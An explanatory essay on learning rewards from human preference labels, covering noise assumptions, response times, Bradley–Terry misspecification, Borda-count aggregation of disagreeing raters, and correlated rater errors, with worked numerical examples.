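Even an error-free chooser can reveal strength of preference if the choices involve risk. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study a person who makes yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. In their example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of c, and failing to treat a real heart attack carries a loss of 1 − c. Together, these values make up the doctor's loss function, which is a reward function that penalizes mistakes.

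If the evidence puts the probability of a heart attack at q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treating is better when q exceeds c, so the doctor's preferences appear as a threshold. If the doctor treats every patient whose probability is 12% or more and nobody at 8% or less, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. If c is 0.1, the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

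Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can find c to any desired precision if enough cases fall near the threshold. If patients' probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 370 decisions would be enough to estimate c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. With a tenth as many patients near the threshold, it would take about 3,700. If every patient either clearly had a heart attack or clearly didn't, the doctor would make the same decisions for any c between 0 and 1, so no method could identify c. Their other example is deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, but people would disagree about one with symptoms and no test result, depending on how they weigh public health against personal freedom.

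The doctor doesn't know whether the patient is having a heart attack, but would make the same decision every time on the same evidence. Because of this uncertainty, each decision is a choice between gambles, and the point where the doctor switches from one gamble to the other shows how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. This measure is a ratio, so its units don't depend on how noisy anyone's choices are.

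The method instead requires the observer to know the probability that the evidence supports in each case, and to assume that the doctor minimises expected loss. If the doctor overestimates the risk, treating patients at 10% in the belief that they are at 20%, the observer would infer that c is 0.1 when it is 0.2. Laidlaw and Russell allow for some imperfect decisions, such as those of a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor is ignoring, identifying c requires further conditions and more decisions.

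### When errors do not track distance

We can infer how strongly a rater prefers an option from how often they choose it only if we know how the two are related. If a rater clicked the wrong button on 10% of comparisons and otherwise made no mistakes, the better answer would win 90% of the time in every pair. The formula would then give a difference of 2.2 for every pair, whether the two answers were close or one was obviously better.

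A few slips of this kind can distort the estimates even when the remaining errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 5% of labels are flipped at random on top of the usual errors. A true difference of 1 would be estimated at about 0.9, a difference of 3 at 2.3, and a difference of 6 at 2.9. The strongest preferences are underestimated most because their estimates depend on shares near 100%, where mistakes should be rare.

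Getting b wrong stretches or shrinks the whole scale. If b is really 1 and we assume it is 2, every estimated difference will be half its true size. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) finds that overestimating b is particularly harmful when learning rewards, and that estimating it from the data helps. Using the wrong kind of model can be more harmful than getting b wrong. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated systematically irrational people as merely noisy, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its initial guess, made before it saw their behaviour. Choice shares alone may not show which model is right, which is one reason researchers have turned to other evidence, such as response times.

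## What has to be assumed about the noise?

The earlier results all depend on assumptions about how people err. Majority voting finds the better answer if the flip rate is below one half, and choice shares give the distances between options if errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the noise can take any form, no set of choice shares, however precise, can establish that a person prefers one option to another. They describe this as well known among specialists but rarely stated.

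Suppose one person chooses repeatedly between x and y. On 80% of occasions x feels better by 0.5, and on the other 20% it feels worse by 7. They pick x 80% of the time, but the average felt difference is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−7) = −1

In a random utility model, the noise averages to zero, so the average felt difference is the true difference. This person therefore prefers y but chooses x 80% of the time, which is their flip rate. A rater might behave like this if x read slightly better than y but contained a serious factual mistake that they noticed only one time in five.

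The person's choices show how often x feels better, but not how much worse it feels on the other occasions. If x felt worse by 2 on those occasions instead of 7, the two options would be equally good on average. If it felt worse by 1, x would be better by 0.2 on average. The person would pick x 80% of the time in all three cases.

### Is the average the right target?

In this argument, the true preference is the average felt value. Someone who thinks that people prefer whatever they would pick on most occasions can read preferences directly from the choice shares and doesn't face this problem. The average seems the better target for the rater who sometimes notices a serious mistake, because the strength of that reaction should count. But averaging makes sense only if felt values on different occasions share a scale.

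In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. They take the sure payment 60% of the time. But when they are in the mood for risk, they value the gamble so highly that its average value to them, across all occasions, is 0.05 higher than that of the sure payment. An economist who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer from the 60% that they value the sure payment more on average.

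The calculation fixes the value of the sure payment at 1 in every mood. If we fix the value of the gamble at 1 instead, every choice stays the same, but the sure payment comes out ahead by about 0.91. The example shows that lopsided noise can arise naturally, but which option the person "really" prefers depends on the choice of scale, which their behaviour can't determine.

### What each assumption buys

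Stronger assumptions about the noise allow stronger conclusions. Response times can often take the place of the next assumption up.

| Assumption about the noise | What choices alone reveal | What response times can add |
|---|---|---|
| It averages to zero | Nothing | Which of two compared options the person prefers |
| It is also symmetric | Which of two compared options the person prefers | The order of some options the person never compared |
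| It also has the same form for every pair | The order of any two options compared with a common third | The exact choice probability for a pair the person never compared |
| Its form is fully specified, as in Bradley–Terry | Sizes of differences and exact choice probabilities | More precision when choices are scarce |

Noise is symmetric if an error of a given size is equally likely in either direction. The felt difference then has the correct sign more than half the time, so the option a person usually picks is the one they prefer. The chooser in the 80% case breaks this assumption because their errors are +1.5 on most occasions and −6 on the rest.

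Symmetric noise alone doesn't let us compare two options through a third. Suppose A is better than z by 1, B is better than z by 2, and the errors are normally distributed. If A is easy to judge against z (a standard deviation of 0.5) and B is hard to judge (a standard deviation of 2), a person picks A over z 98% of the time and B over z only 84% of the time, even though B is better than A. This can't happen if the noise has the same distribution for every pair, an assumption economists call Fechnerian after the psychologist Gustav Fechner.

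Choices can sometimes refute one of these assumptions. For example, symmetric noise can't produce a cycle in which someone usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. But choices can't confirm an assumption, because nobody observes the felt values directly. The wrong assumption can change a study's conclusions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Buschena and Zilberman of how people choose between gambles. When the analysis assumed that every choice was equally noisy, alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, fit the data better than the theory did. When the analysis allowed the noise to vary between choices, the alternatives did no better.

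### Using response times instead

People tend to decide faster when options are further apart. Psychologists call this pattern the chronometric function, and have found it in tasks ranging from saying which of two numbers is larger to picking a favourite colour. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a choice takes less time when the felt difference on that occasion is larger. The observer doesn't need to know how steeply the time falls as the difference grows.

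Let p be the share of choices that go to x, F_x(t) the fraction of x choices that take no longer than t, and F_y(t) the same fraction for y. Their main theorem states that the person likes x at least as much as y if

F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_x(t) for every time t

In other words, by any deadline we set, the person has picked x at least as often as y. If they have also picked x more often than y by at least one deadline, they strictly prefer x.

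This is because choices made by a given deadline come from felt differences above a certain size. If x leads at every deadline, then for any size, x feels better by more than that amount at least as often as y does, so the average felt difference can't favour y.

In the 80% case, p / (1 − p) is 4. Suppose that the response time in seconds is 7 divided by the size of the felt difference, so that x choices take 14 seconds and y choices take 1 second. At a deadline of 5 seconds, the person has made all of their y choices and none of their x choices. The inequality would require 1 ≤ 0, so it fails, and the observer avoids concluding from the 80% share that the person prefers x. (Strictly, the theorem requires noise without gaps, but spreading a little probability between the two felt values would not change this outcome.)

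The observer can't conclude that the person prefers y either, because the same test for y fails at 14 seconds, by which time the person has picked x more often. The times show that the y choices came from larger felt differences, but not how much larger. If x had felt worse by only 0.6 when the person chose y, the y choices would still have been faster, but x would have been better by 0.28 on average. Someone who knew the exact formula for response times could convert 14 seconds and 1 second back into felt differences of 0.5 and −7, and recover the true difference of −1.

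An economist loses little by being this cautious if the usual assumptions are correct. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that whenever the noise is symmetric and response times follow the chronometric pattern, the inequality identifies every preference correctly. For common models such as Bradley–Terry, this remains true even if response times also vary for unrelated reasons. An economist who believes in Bradley–Terry would therefore reach the same ranking with this test, and would be protected if that belief were wrong. However, these results assume that the full distribution of response times is known. A finite sample contains few very fast choices, so the inequality is hard to check at short deadlines.

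The chronometric pattern can also fail. If the rater finds the factual mistake in x only by reading slowly, their y choices would be slow even though they felt strongly about them. The inequality would hold, and we would wrongly conclude that the rater prefers x.

### Comparing options nobody put side by side

With symmetric noise, response times can also show which of two options a person prefers when they have never compared the two. In the example with A, B and z, the person picks z over A 2.3% of the time. By symmetry, they feel a lead for A of more than twice its true size equally often. These are their fastest A choices, so the slowest of them marks a felt lead of exactly twice the true one. By the same response-time formula, that choice takes 3.5 seconds. The corresponding B choice, 19% of the way through the B choices from fastest to slowest, takes 1.75 seconds. The B choice is faster,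 so B's true lead over z is larger and the person prefers B to A. Comparing average times would be unreliable, because the right percentile depends on the choice shares.

If the noise also has the same form for every pair, response times give exact choice probabilities. Suppose the person picks x over z 90% of the time and y over z 75% of the time. The felt lead of y over z exceeds its true size on half of all occasions, which is two-thirds of the occasions on which they pick y. Larger felt leads produce faster choices, so the response time within which they make two-thirds of their y choices corresponds to the true lead. If 83% of the x choices are faster than that, the felt lead of x over z exceeds the true lead of y over z on 0.9 × 0.83, or 75%, of occasions, which is also how often the person would pick x over y. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 75% too, but it has to assume the logistic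 curve.

### Response times in practice

Several papers from 2025 turn this idea into methods for estimating rewards. Two of them use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each option. The greater the difference in rewards, the faster the evidence drifts towards the better option. Without the response times, this model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With them, it gives a simple formula (in units where the thresholds are at +1 and −1):

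difference in rewards = average choice / average response time

where a choice of x counts as +1 and a choice of y as −1.

Response times are most useful where choices are nearly unanimous. If the difference is 3 in these units, the person errs about once in 400 choices, and if it is 6, about once in 160,000. Distinguishing these cases using only choices would take a huge number of labels, but the average response time in the second case is half as long. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially if the estimate also uses response times. The proof covers rewards that are a weighted sum of features.

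They also trained a reward model on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images, and the version that used response times learned the rewards more accurately. But the true rewards came from an existing scoring model, and the choices and response times came from a drift-diffusion simulation. The experiment shows that the method works if raters behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but it doesn't test whether real raters do.

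In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) tested a related method on data from 100 people, who had each made about 140 choices between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The average error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without, a difference of about half a choice per person. For almost 90% of participants, the estimated value of delayed money was also higher when the model included response times. The better predictions are some reason to believe these estimates, but there was no independent record of the participants' true preferences.

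These methods don't solve the problem of lopsided noise. An average response time is always positive, so the formula always identifies the option that the person picks more often as the preferred one. In the 80% case, the average choice is 0.6 and the average time is 11.4 seconds, so the formula identifies x as the preferred option. In these methods, response times help to measure the strength of a preference, but inferring its direction still requires an assumption about the noise. Echenique and colleagues prove, however, that the formula still works under one departure from the basic model, in which the person starts each decision leaning one way, as long as these leanings average to zero.

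Response times are harder to interpret when people judge text. A rater comparing the 356-word necklace answer with the 53-word one spends much of the time reading, and some raters read faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater. Its reward model learns to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the rater chose faster. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data.

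The method did not help with the real response times in MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because raters also had to report the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and justify their choices, all of which added to the recorded time. Agreement among the four raters was a better guide to strength of preference. Using it raised the model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. Raters' own reports of whether an answer was slightly or clearly better added 0.6 points, a gain that could have been due to chance.

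### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Most reward models are trained without response times and assume Bradley–Terry. Pukdee and colleagues work out what such a model learns if the assumption is false. They start from the fact that comparison data contain only the share of labels favouring each answer in the pairs that raters compared, so any prediction about other pairs comes from the model.

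The Bradley–Terry model can match the observed preference shares exactly only if the odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1. If raters favour A over C by only 2 to 1, no set of rewards fits all three results. But if nobody compares A with C, some set of rewards always fits the other two results, so we can't tell from the data that the 6 to 1 prediction is wrong.

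A perfect fit doesn't show that the rewards describe anyone's preferences either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model always fits if the winning answers come from one source and the losing answers come independently from another. A developer could produce such data by pairing answers from a strong language model with answers from a weak one and always labelling the strong model's answer as the winner. The reward of each answer would be the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often the strong model produces it and how often the weak one does. An answer that the strong model produces three times as often as the weak one would get a reward of about 1.1, even if no person had judged it.

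When the model can't fit the real shares, training on unlimited data leads to the rewards whose predicted shares are closest to them on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Each pair counts in proportion to how often raters compare it, so the learned ranking can depend on which comparisons the developer collected.

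For example, suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. Such a cycle can also come from people with different tastes. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If A–B and B–C each make up 45% of the comparisons and C–A only 10%, the best fit ranks A first and C last. It predicts that A will beat C 71% of the time, but C wins 70% of the time. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only confirm this ranking.

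### Margins and connections

Even with the right assumptions, a learner has only a limited number of choices to learn from. Economists and computer scientists have studied how fast it can approach the true preference. Echenique and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chambers and co-authors on this question for a loss based on the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs that appear in opposite orders in two rankings.

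Other results they review assume that every pair has an error rate below some known limit under one half, and that no two options are too close in value. The best of these methods need on the order of 1/ε² choices to predict choices to within ε of that limit, so halving ε takes four times as many. With response times, Echenique and colleagues need on the order of 1/ε choices to identify the preferred option with a similar degree of error, so halving ε only doubles the number. The comparison is not entirely even, because their proof also assumes the drift-diffusion model.

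For Bradley–Terry, the amount of data needed also depends on the margins between answers and on how well the comparisons connect them. An error in the estimated difference between two answers reverses their order only if it is larger than the true difference, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide. The better connected the answers are, the better accuracy on the pairs that raters compared carries over to the other pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that is inversely proportional to this connectivity.

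The difference between two answers is harder to estimate precisely when only a long chain of comparisons connects them. Suppose raters compare each of 16 answers only with its neighbours in a line, and we estimate each of the 15 differences between neighbours with a standard error of 0.1. The errors accumulate, so the difference between the first and last answers has a standard error of about 0.39. Reducing that to 0.1 would take 15 times as many labels.

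Even a large dataset can also give imprecise estimates if few labels connect two groups of items. If only 100 of 10,000 labels compare a poem with a recipe, and the rest compare poems with poems or recipes with recipes, the position of the poems relative to the recipes depends on those 100. If the poem and the recipe differ by about 1, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.23, even if we knew all the differences within each group exactly.

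Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors in simulations with 16 items. When they spread the true scores evenly without changing their order, a neural network learned the order more accurately, especially from few comparisons. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was poor, and sometimes even when it was good. Choosing pairs to improve connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide enough. A developer can decide which answers raters compare, but can't make people care more about the difference between them. The margins are also hard to measure in advance, since they depend on the preferences the developer is trying to learn.

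## What is recovered when people disagree with one another?

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single reward, but most preference datasets pool labels from many people with different preferences. If the labels for a pair of answers split 50/50, every rater may be torn, two equal camps may hold firm and opposite views, or raters may have no preference but be required to pick an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no test based only on anonymous two-way labels can reliably tell such populations apart, however many labels there are.

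Asking some raters the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement comes from lasting differences between them. If A gets 60% of the labels, two different raters disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If raters who answer twice contradict themselves only 20% of the time, the remaining 28 percentage points come from lasting differences between people. There would be no lasting differences if raters contradicted themselves 48% of the time. This calculation assumes that raters give their second answer independently of the first, so those who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. Repeated questions also can't distinguish raters who are torn between the options from those who have no preference. Distinguishing them requires an option to abstain.

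A lasting difference between raters can come from a repeated mistake, such as misreading a prompt the same way every time, rather than from taste. Saravanan and colleagues accept this and claim only to separate lasting disagreement from the other kinds.

### Three votes against two

Even if we know everyone's ranking exactly, what the group prefers depends on the rule we use to combine the rankings. Suppose three people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so a majority vote picks A.

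The Borda count, another voting rule, gives each answer two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. A gets 6 points, all from the three people who rank it first, and C gets 2. B wins with 7 points, 3 from those three people and 4 from the other two.

Dropping C from the data reverses this result. With only two answers, a first place is worth one point, and A wins by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. C mattered because the two people who prefer B rank C between B and A, which the Borda count scores as a wide preference for B over A. Their preference may be that strong, but the wide margin could also be an accident of which other answers were in the data.

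Majority voting has a different problem. If one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each person is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, so no answer beats both others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, relates such problems to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into one ranking can do all of the following: accept any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid simply copying one person, and order each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair. The Borda count fails the last requirement, as dropping C showed.

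### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method of fitting a reward model to pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. This can be the rater's identity, the instructions they followed, or a passing error of judgment, so the result covers noise as well as disagreement.

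The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair compared equally often. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer matches the data. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted win rate, so the answers with the highest average win rates must get the highest rewards. Ranking answers by average win rate is the same as ranking them by Borda count.

In the example with five people, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B 70% and C 20%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives rewards of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but they choose A over B 60% of the time. These rewards are the closest that a single set can get to the data, in the sense that Pukdee and colleagues describe. More labels of the same kind would not change the result.

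Comparisons with an answer count for more if that answer appears more often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this for direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. In our example, if A and B are equally common, A wins when C makes up less than a fifth of the answers, B wins when C makes up more, and they tie at exactly a fifth.

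Shirali and colleagues checked how often this matters using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents from their answers, then calculated Borda rankings with the options sampled in different proportions. The ranking could change on 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option on 136. On half of the 306, a modest change in the proportions was enough. The 20% may not carry over to chatbot data, because a model derived the rewards from survey answers.

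### When the majority cares less

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect on people with the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and say no, so the chatbot mentions the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students miss information they need to plan how to pay for college.

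For example, suppose that seeing the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the other 20%. The average value is 1.2, so showing the information is better on average, but four out of five labels are against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, such as a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet these conditions, because a few people have a large stake in one particular answer.

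The Borda count can put the wrong answer first even when the majority favours the better answer in every pair. Suppose the three people who rank A first value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the other two value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The averages are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so the majority favours the answer with the higher average in every pair, but the Borda count puts B first. Now suppose the three value A at only 2 and the other two value B at 10. The averages become 1.2 for A and 4.6 for B, although all five people rank the answers as before. No method that uses only their comparisons can get both cases right, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit holds in general.

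The Borda count in effect replaces how strongly a person prefers an option with the option's place in their ranking. This works against low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. The Borda count can also reward lying. If the three people who like A best pretended to rank B last, A would have 6 points, C 5 and B 4, so their favourite would win.

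A proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to give each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that answer. In the test dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and the model wasn't told which instruction applied. The method detected that the data mixed two standards. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the two combined.

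Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 13% of the time when it scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, and 32% of the time without this cautious scoring. With the cautious scoring, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks therefore depended on a new rule for combining the two standards, which gives heavy weight to a strong objection on either one.

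### What two-way comparisons leave out

A developer might prefer to learn what different groups want before deciding how to combine their preferences. Comparing answers two at a time doesn't provide enough information to do this. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, half the people rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair of answers splits 50/50 in both populations. But if a developer could offer two answers and let people choose, the first population would want A and C, and the second would want B and C. Asking people to pick the best of all three would distinguish the populations, because half of the first would pick A and nobody in the second would.

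Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that when each person supplies only a limited amount of data, two-way comparisons don't identify the mix of preferences in a population, no matter how many people take part. Rankings of three or more answers do identify it, even if the rankings are incomplete.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a model in which people's rewards for different options are jointly normal and can be correlated. For example, fans of independent films might also like foreign ones but be less keen on Hollywood blockbusters (MIT News, *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, 2026). If all the films have the same average reward, every pair splits 50/50 regardless of the correlations, so two-way comparisons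 can't reveal the correlations. The paper shows that two-way comparisons aren't enough to recover them when the averages differ either. If people instead pick the best of three options, their choices identify both the averages and the correlations, apart from the zero point and units of the scale.

Ignoring these correlations can lead to bad predictions. Suppose half of all raters want a long answer and half want a short one, and a developer adds a second long answer that is almost identical to the first. Every pair splits evenly, so all three answers get the same reward. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options then predicts that each will get a third of the choices, so two-thirds of raters will pick a long answer, but only half actually will. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues trace this problem to a 1960 example about red and blue buses.

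Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a method for using the richer data. It alternates between estimating each rater's type and training a separate language model for each type. A further step produces a single model meant to keep the worst-off type's regret small, where regret is how far a type falls short of what it could have had. But raters need some effort to provide the extra information. Constantinos Daskalakis, one of the researchers behind the best-of-three result, told MIT News that comparing two things is much easier for people than giving each a precise score, which is one reason two-way comparisons became so common.

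### Learning the average

A developer who has to give everyone the same answers may only need to know the average reward, not the full mix of preferences. Shirali and colleagues argue that a weighted average is the natural target because choices don't fix the zero point of anyone's rewards. For example, adding 100 to all of one group's rewards wouldn't change that group's choices. It would raise every answer's average by the same amount, so the ranking by average reward would stay the same. But it could change a ranking based on how well each answer serves the group that values it least.

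The average requires rewards to be in the same units for everyone. Bradley–Terry rewards aren't, so a careful rater can count for more than a careless one whose preferences are just as strong.

Even if we accept the average as the target, anonymous labels don't identify it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which most people have a mild preference and the rest have a strong one. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 10, and everyone errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A gets 51% of the labels, but B is better by 2.3 on average. The labels would look the same if everyone preferred A by about 0.05. The same problem arose with the single person who picked x 80% of the time but preferred y on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that even the ranking by average reward can't be learned from anonymous labels when there are two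 or more types of people.

A little information about the raters helps. If the data shows which pairs of labels came from the same person, a developer can estimate how much rewards vary between people and use this estimate to correct the language model's training. Shirali and colleagues simulated a population with three types of people. Ordinary training favoured the answers preferred by the middle type, even though the answers preferred by the other two types had a higher average reward. The correction is only approximate, but it moved the model towards the answers with the highest average reward.

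The average preference can be learned exactly if every type labels every pair. Suppose one type prefers A by 2 and another prefers B by 1. The odds of choosing A are e² to 1 for the first type and e⁻¹ to 1 for the second. When the two types agree, the odds that they both chose A are the product of these, or e to 1. The logarithm of e is 1, and dividing that by the number of types gives 0.5, the average of 2 and −1.

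This method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. If there were ten types, each equally likely to choose either answer, only one comparison in 512 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, the kind of direct training they study cannot avoid this waste. A developer can avoid it by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the models' scores, but this takes more training and requires knowing who belongs to which type.

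They also tested unanimous labels on a language model, using simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. To create the unanimous labels, they redrew the three rater types' labels for each pair until all three matched. The result shows how useful such labels are, but doesn't include much of the cost of collecting them.

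### The sign estimator

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, concludes that two-way labels from people with different preferences can't be disentangled without additional structure. Aouad and colleagues supply this structure by assuming that people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that a departure in one direction is as common as an equal departure in the other. The majority then favours the answer with the higher average reward in every pair, just as one person's more frequent choice shows their preference when the noise is symmetric.

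Standard training can still get the average wrong under this assumption. Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data, standard training gives the most weight to people who are nearly undecided and the least to those with strong preferences. Their sign estimator fits rewards to agree with as many labels as possible. In the example with five people, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 11 of the 15 votes and B, A, C agrees with 10, so the sign estimator ranks A first, whereas the Borda count ranks B first.

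The method's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels. Counting agreements is also awkward for training, because a small change in the rewards usually doesn't change the count. Aouad and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation of the count.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted rewards to these probabilities and treated the average reward as the truth. Standard training ranked about 12% of pairs differently from this average, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three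 or five types, even though that method used information about which labels came from the same person.

The simulated preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. However, 200 people simulated by a language model may not disagree with one another as real people do. Any two simulated people differed, on average, by only about 10 percentage points in their chance of preferring a given answer. When Aouad and colleagues exaggerated the differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew.

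The sign estimator doesn't help when preferences are lopsided. In the 70/30 example, A still gets 51% of the labels, so the method picks A, although B is much better on average. It would also reject the Pell Grant information.

### Minority views

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as noise. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on how people label data for machine learning. They criticise what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, the mistake of modelling cultural differences as random error. In one study they cite, community members marked more social media posts from vulnerable groups in Chicago as aggressive than students did. If students had supplied most of the labels, a majority vote would have discarded the judgments of the people who knew the community best.

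Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, report that combined labels agree more with white raters than with others, and that white raters are overrepresented on some recruitment platforms. Recruiting a more representative group would help, but they argue that majority voting would still discard the views of whoever was outnumbered. Munir and colleagues add that raters may hide their disagreement because some platforms reject work that deviates from the instructions and don't pay for it. Asking such raters twice would not reveal their real views.

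However, keeping every label doesn't settle what a system should do. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that models typically produce a single output even when researchers have modelled many opinions. Producing that output requires a rule for combining the opinions, and Arrow's theorem means that every rule for combining rankings has drawbacks. Fleisig and colleagues also accept that some labels are careless and that developers need to remove them. One approach they describe is to check raters' attention with questions on which nobody could reasonably disagree, instead of penalising raters for departing from the majority.

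Personalisation avoids some of these conflicts by giving people different answers. Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may still be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They call the choice of rule "inherently a social and policy question", and suggest that a policymaker might reasonably give extra weight to disadvantaged people. Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to pooled labels are also choosing a rule, the Borda count, whose weights depend on which answers they collected.

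## Why does more data not remove systematic errors?

Averaging removes only the part of an error that differs from one rater to the next. Suppose several people score the same answer, and each score misses the true value by an error with variance s². If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, the average of n scores has a variance of

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Each rater's error can be written as the sum of a shared part, which is the same for every rater and has variance rs², and an individual part with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging the scores of n raters divides the variance of the individual part by n but leaves the shared part unchanged, because every score contains it. The variance of the average's error therefore never falls below rs², however many raters take part.

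The table gives the number of independent raters who would be as precise as a group whose errors are correlated.

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 5.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand raters are worth about five independent ones, and another thousand would add almost nothing.

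This limit applies to repeated judgments of the same answers. Labels on new pairs can still help if the shared errors vary from pair to pair. For example, ambiguous prompts might lead every rater to favour the longer answer on some pairs and the shorter one on others, and across thousands of prompts these mistakes would cancel in the estimated weight on length. With r at 0.2, a developer who can afford 10,000 labels would therefore do better to collect one label on each of 10,000 pairs than four on each of 2,500. The second plan would be worth only about 6,250 independent labels. But if raters overvalue length on every pair, neither plan removes the error.

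### When most raters are wrong

Suppose the necklace raters would on reflection prefer the short answer three to one, which is a reward difference of 1.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose also that they are swayed by length, so that every 100 extra words add 0.5 to how good an answer feels without making it more useful to them. The long answer has 303 more words, which add about 1.5. It therefore feels better than the short answer by 0.4, and the raters choose the short answer in only 40% of labels.

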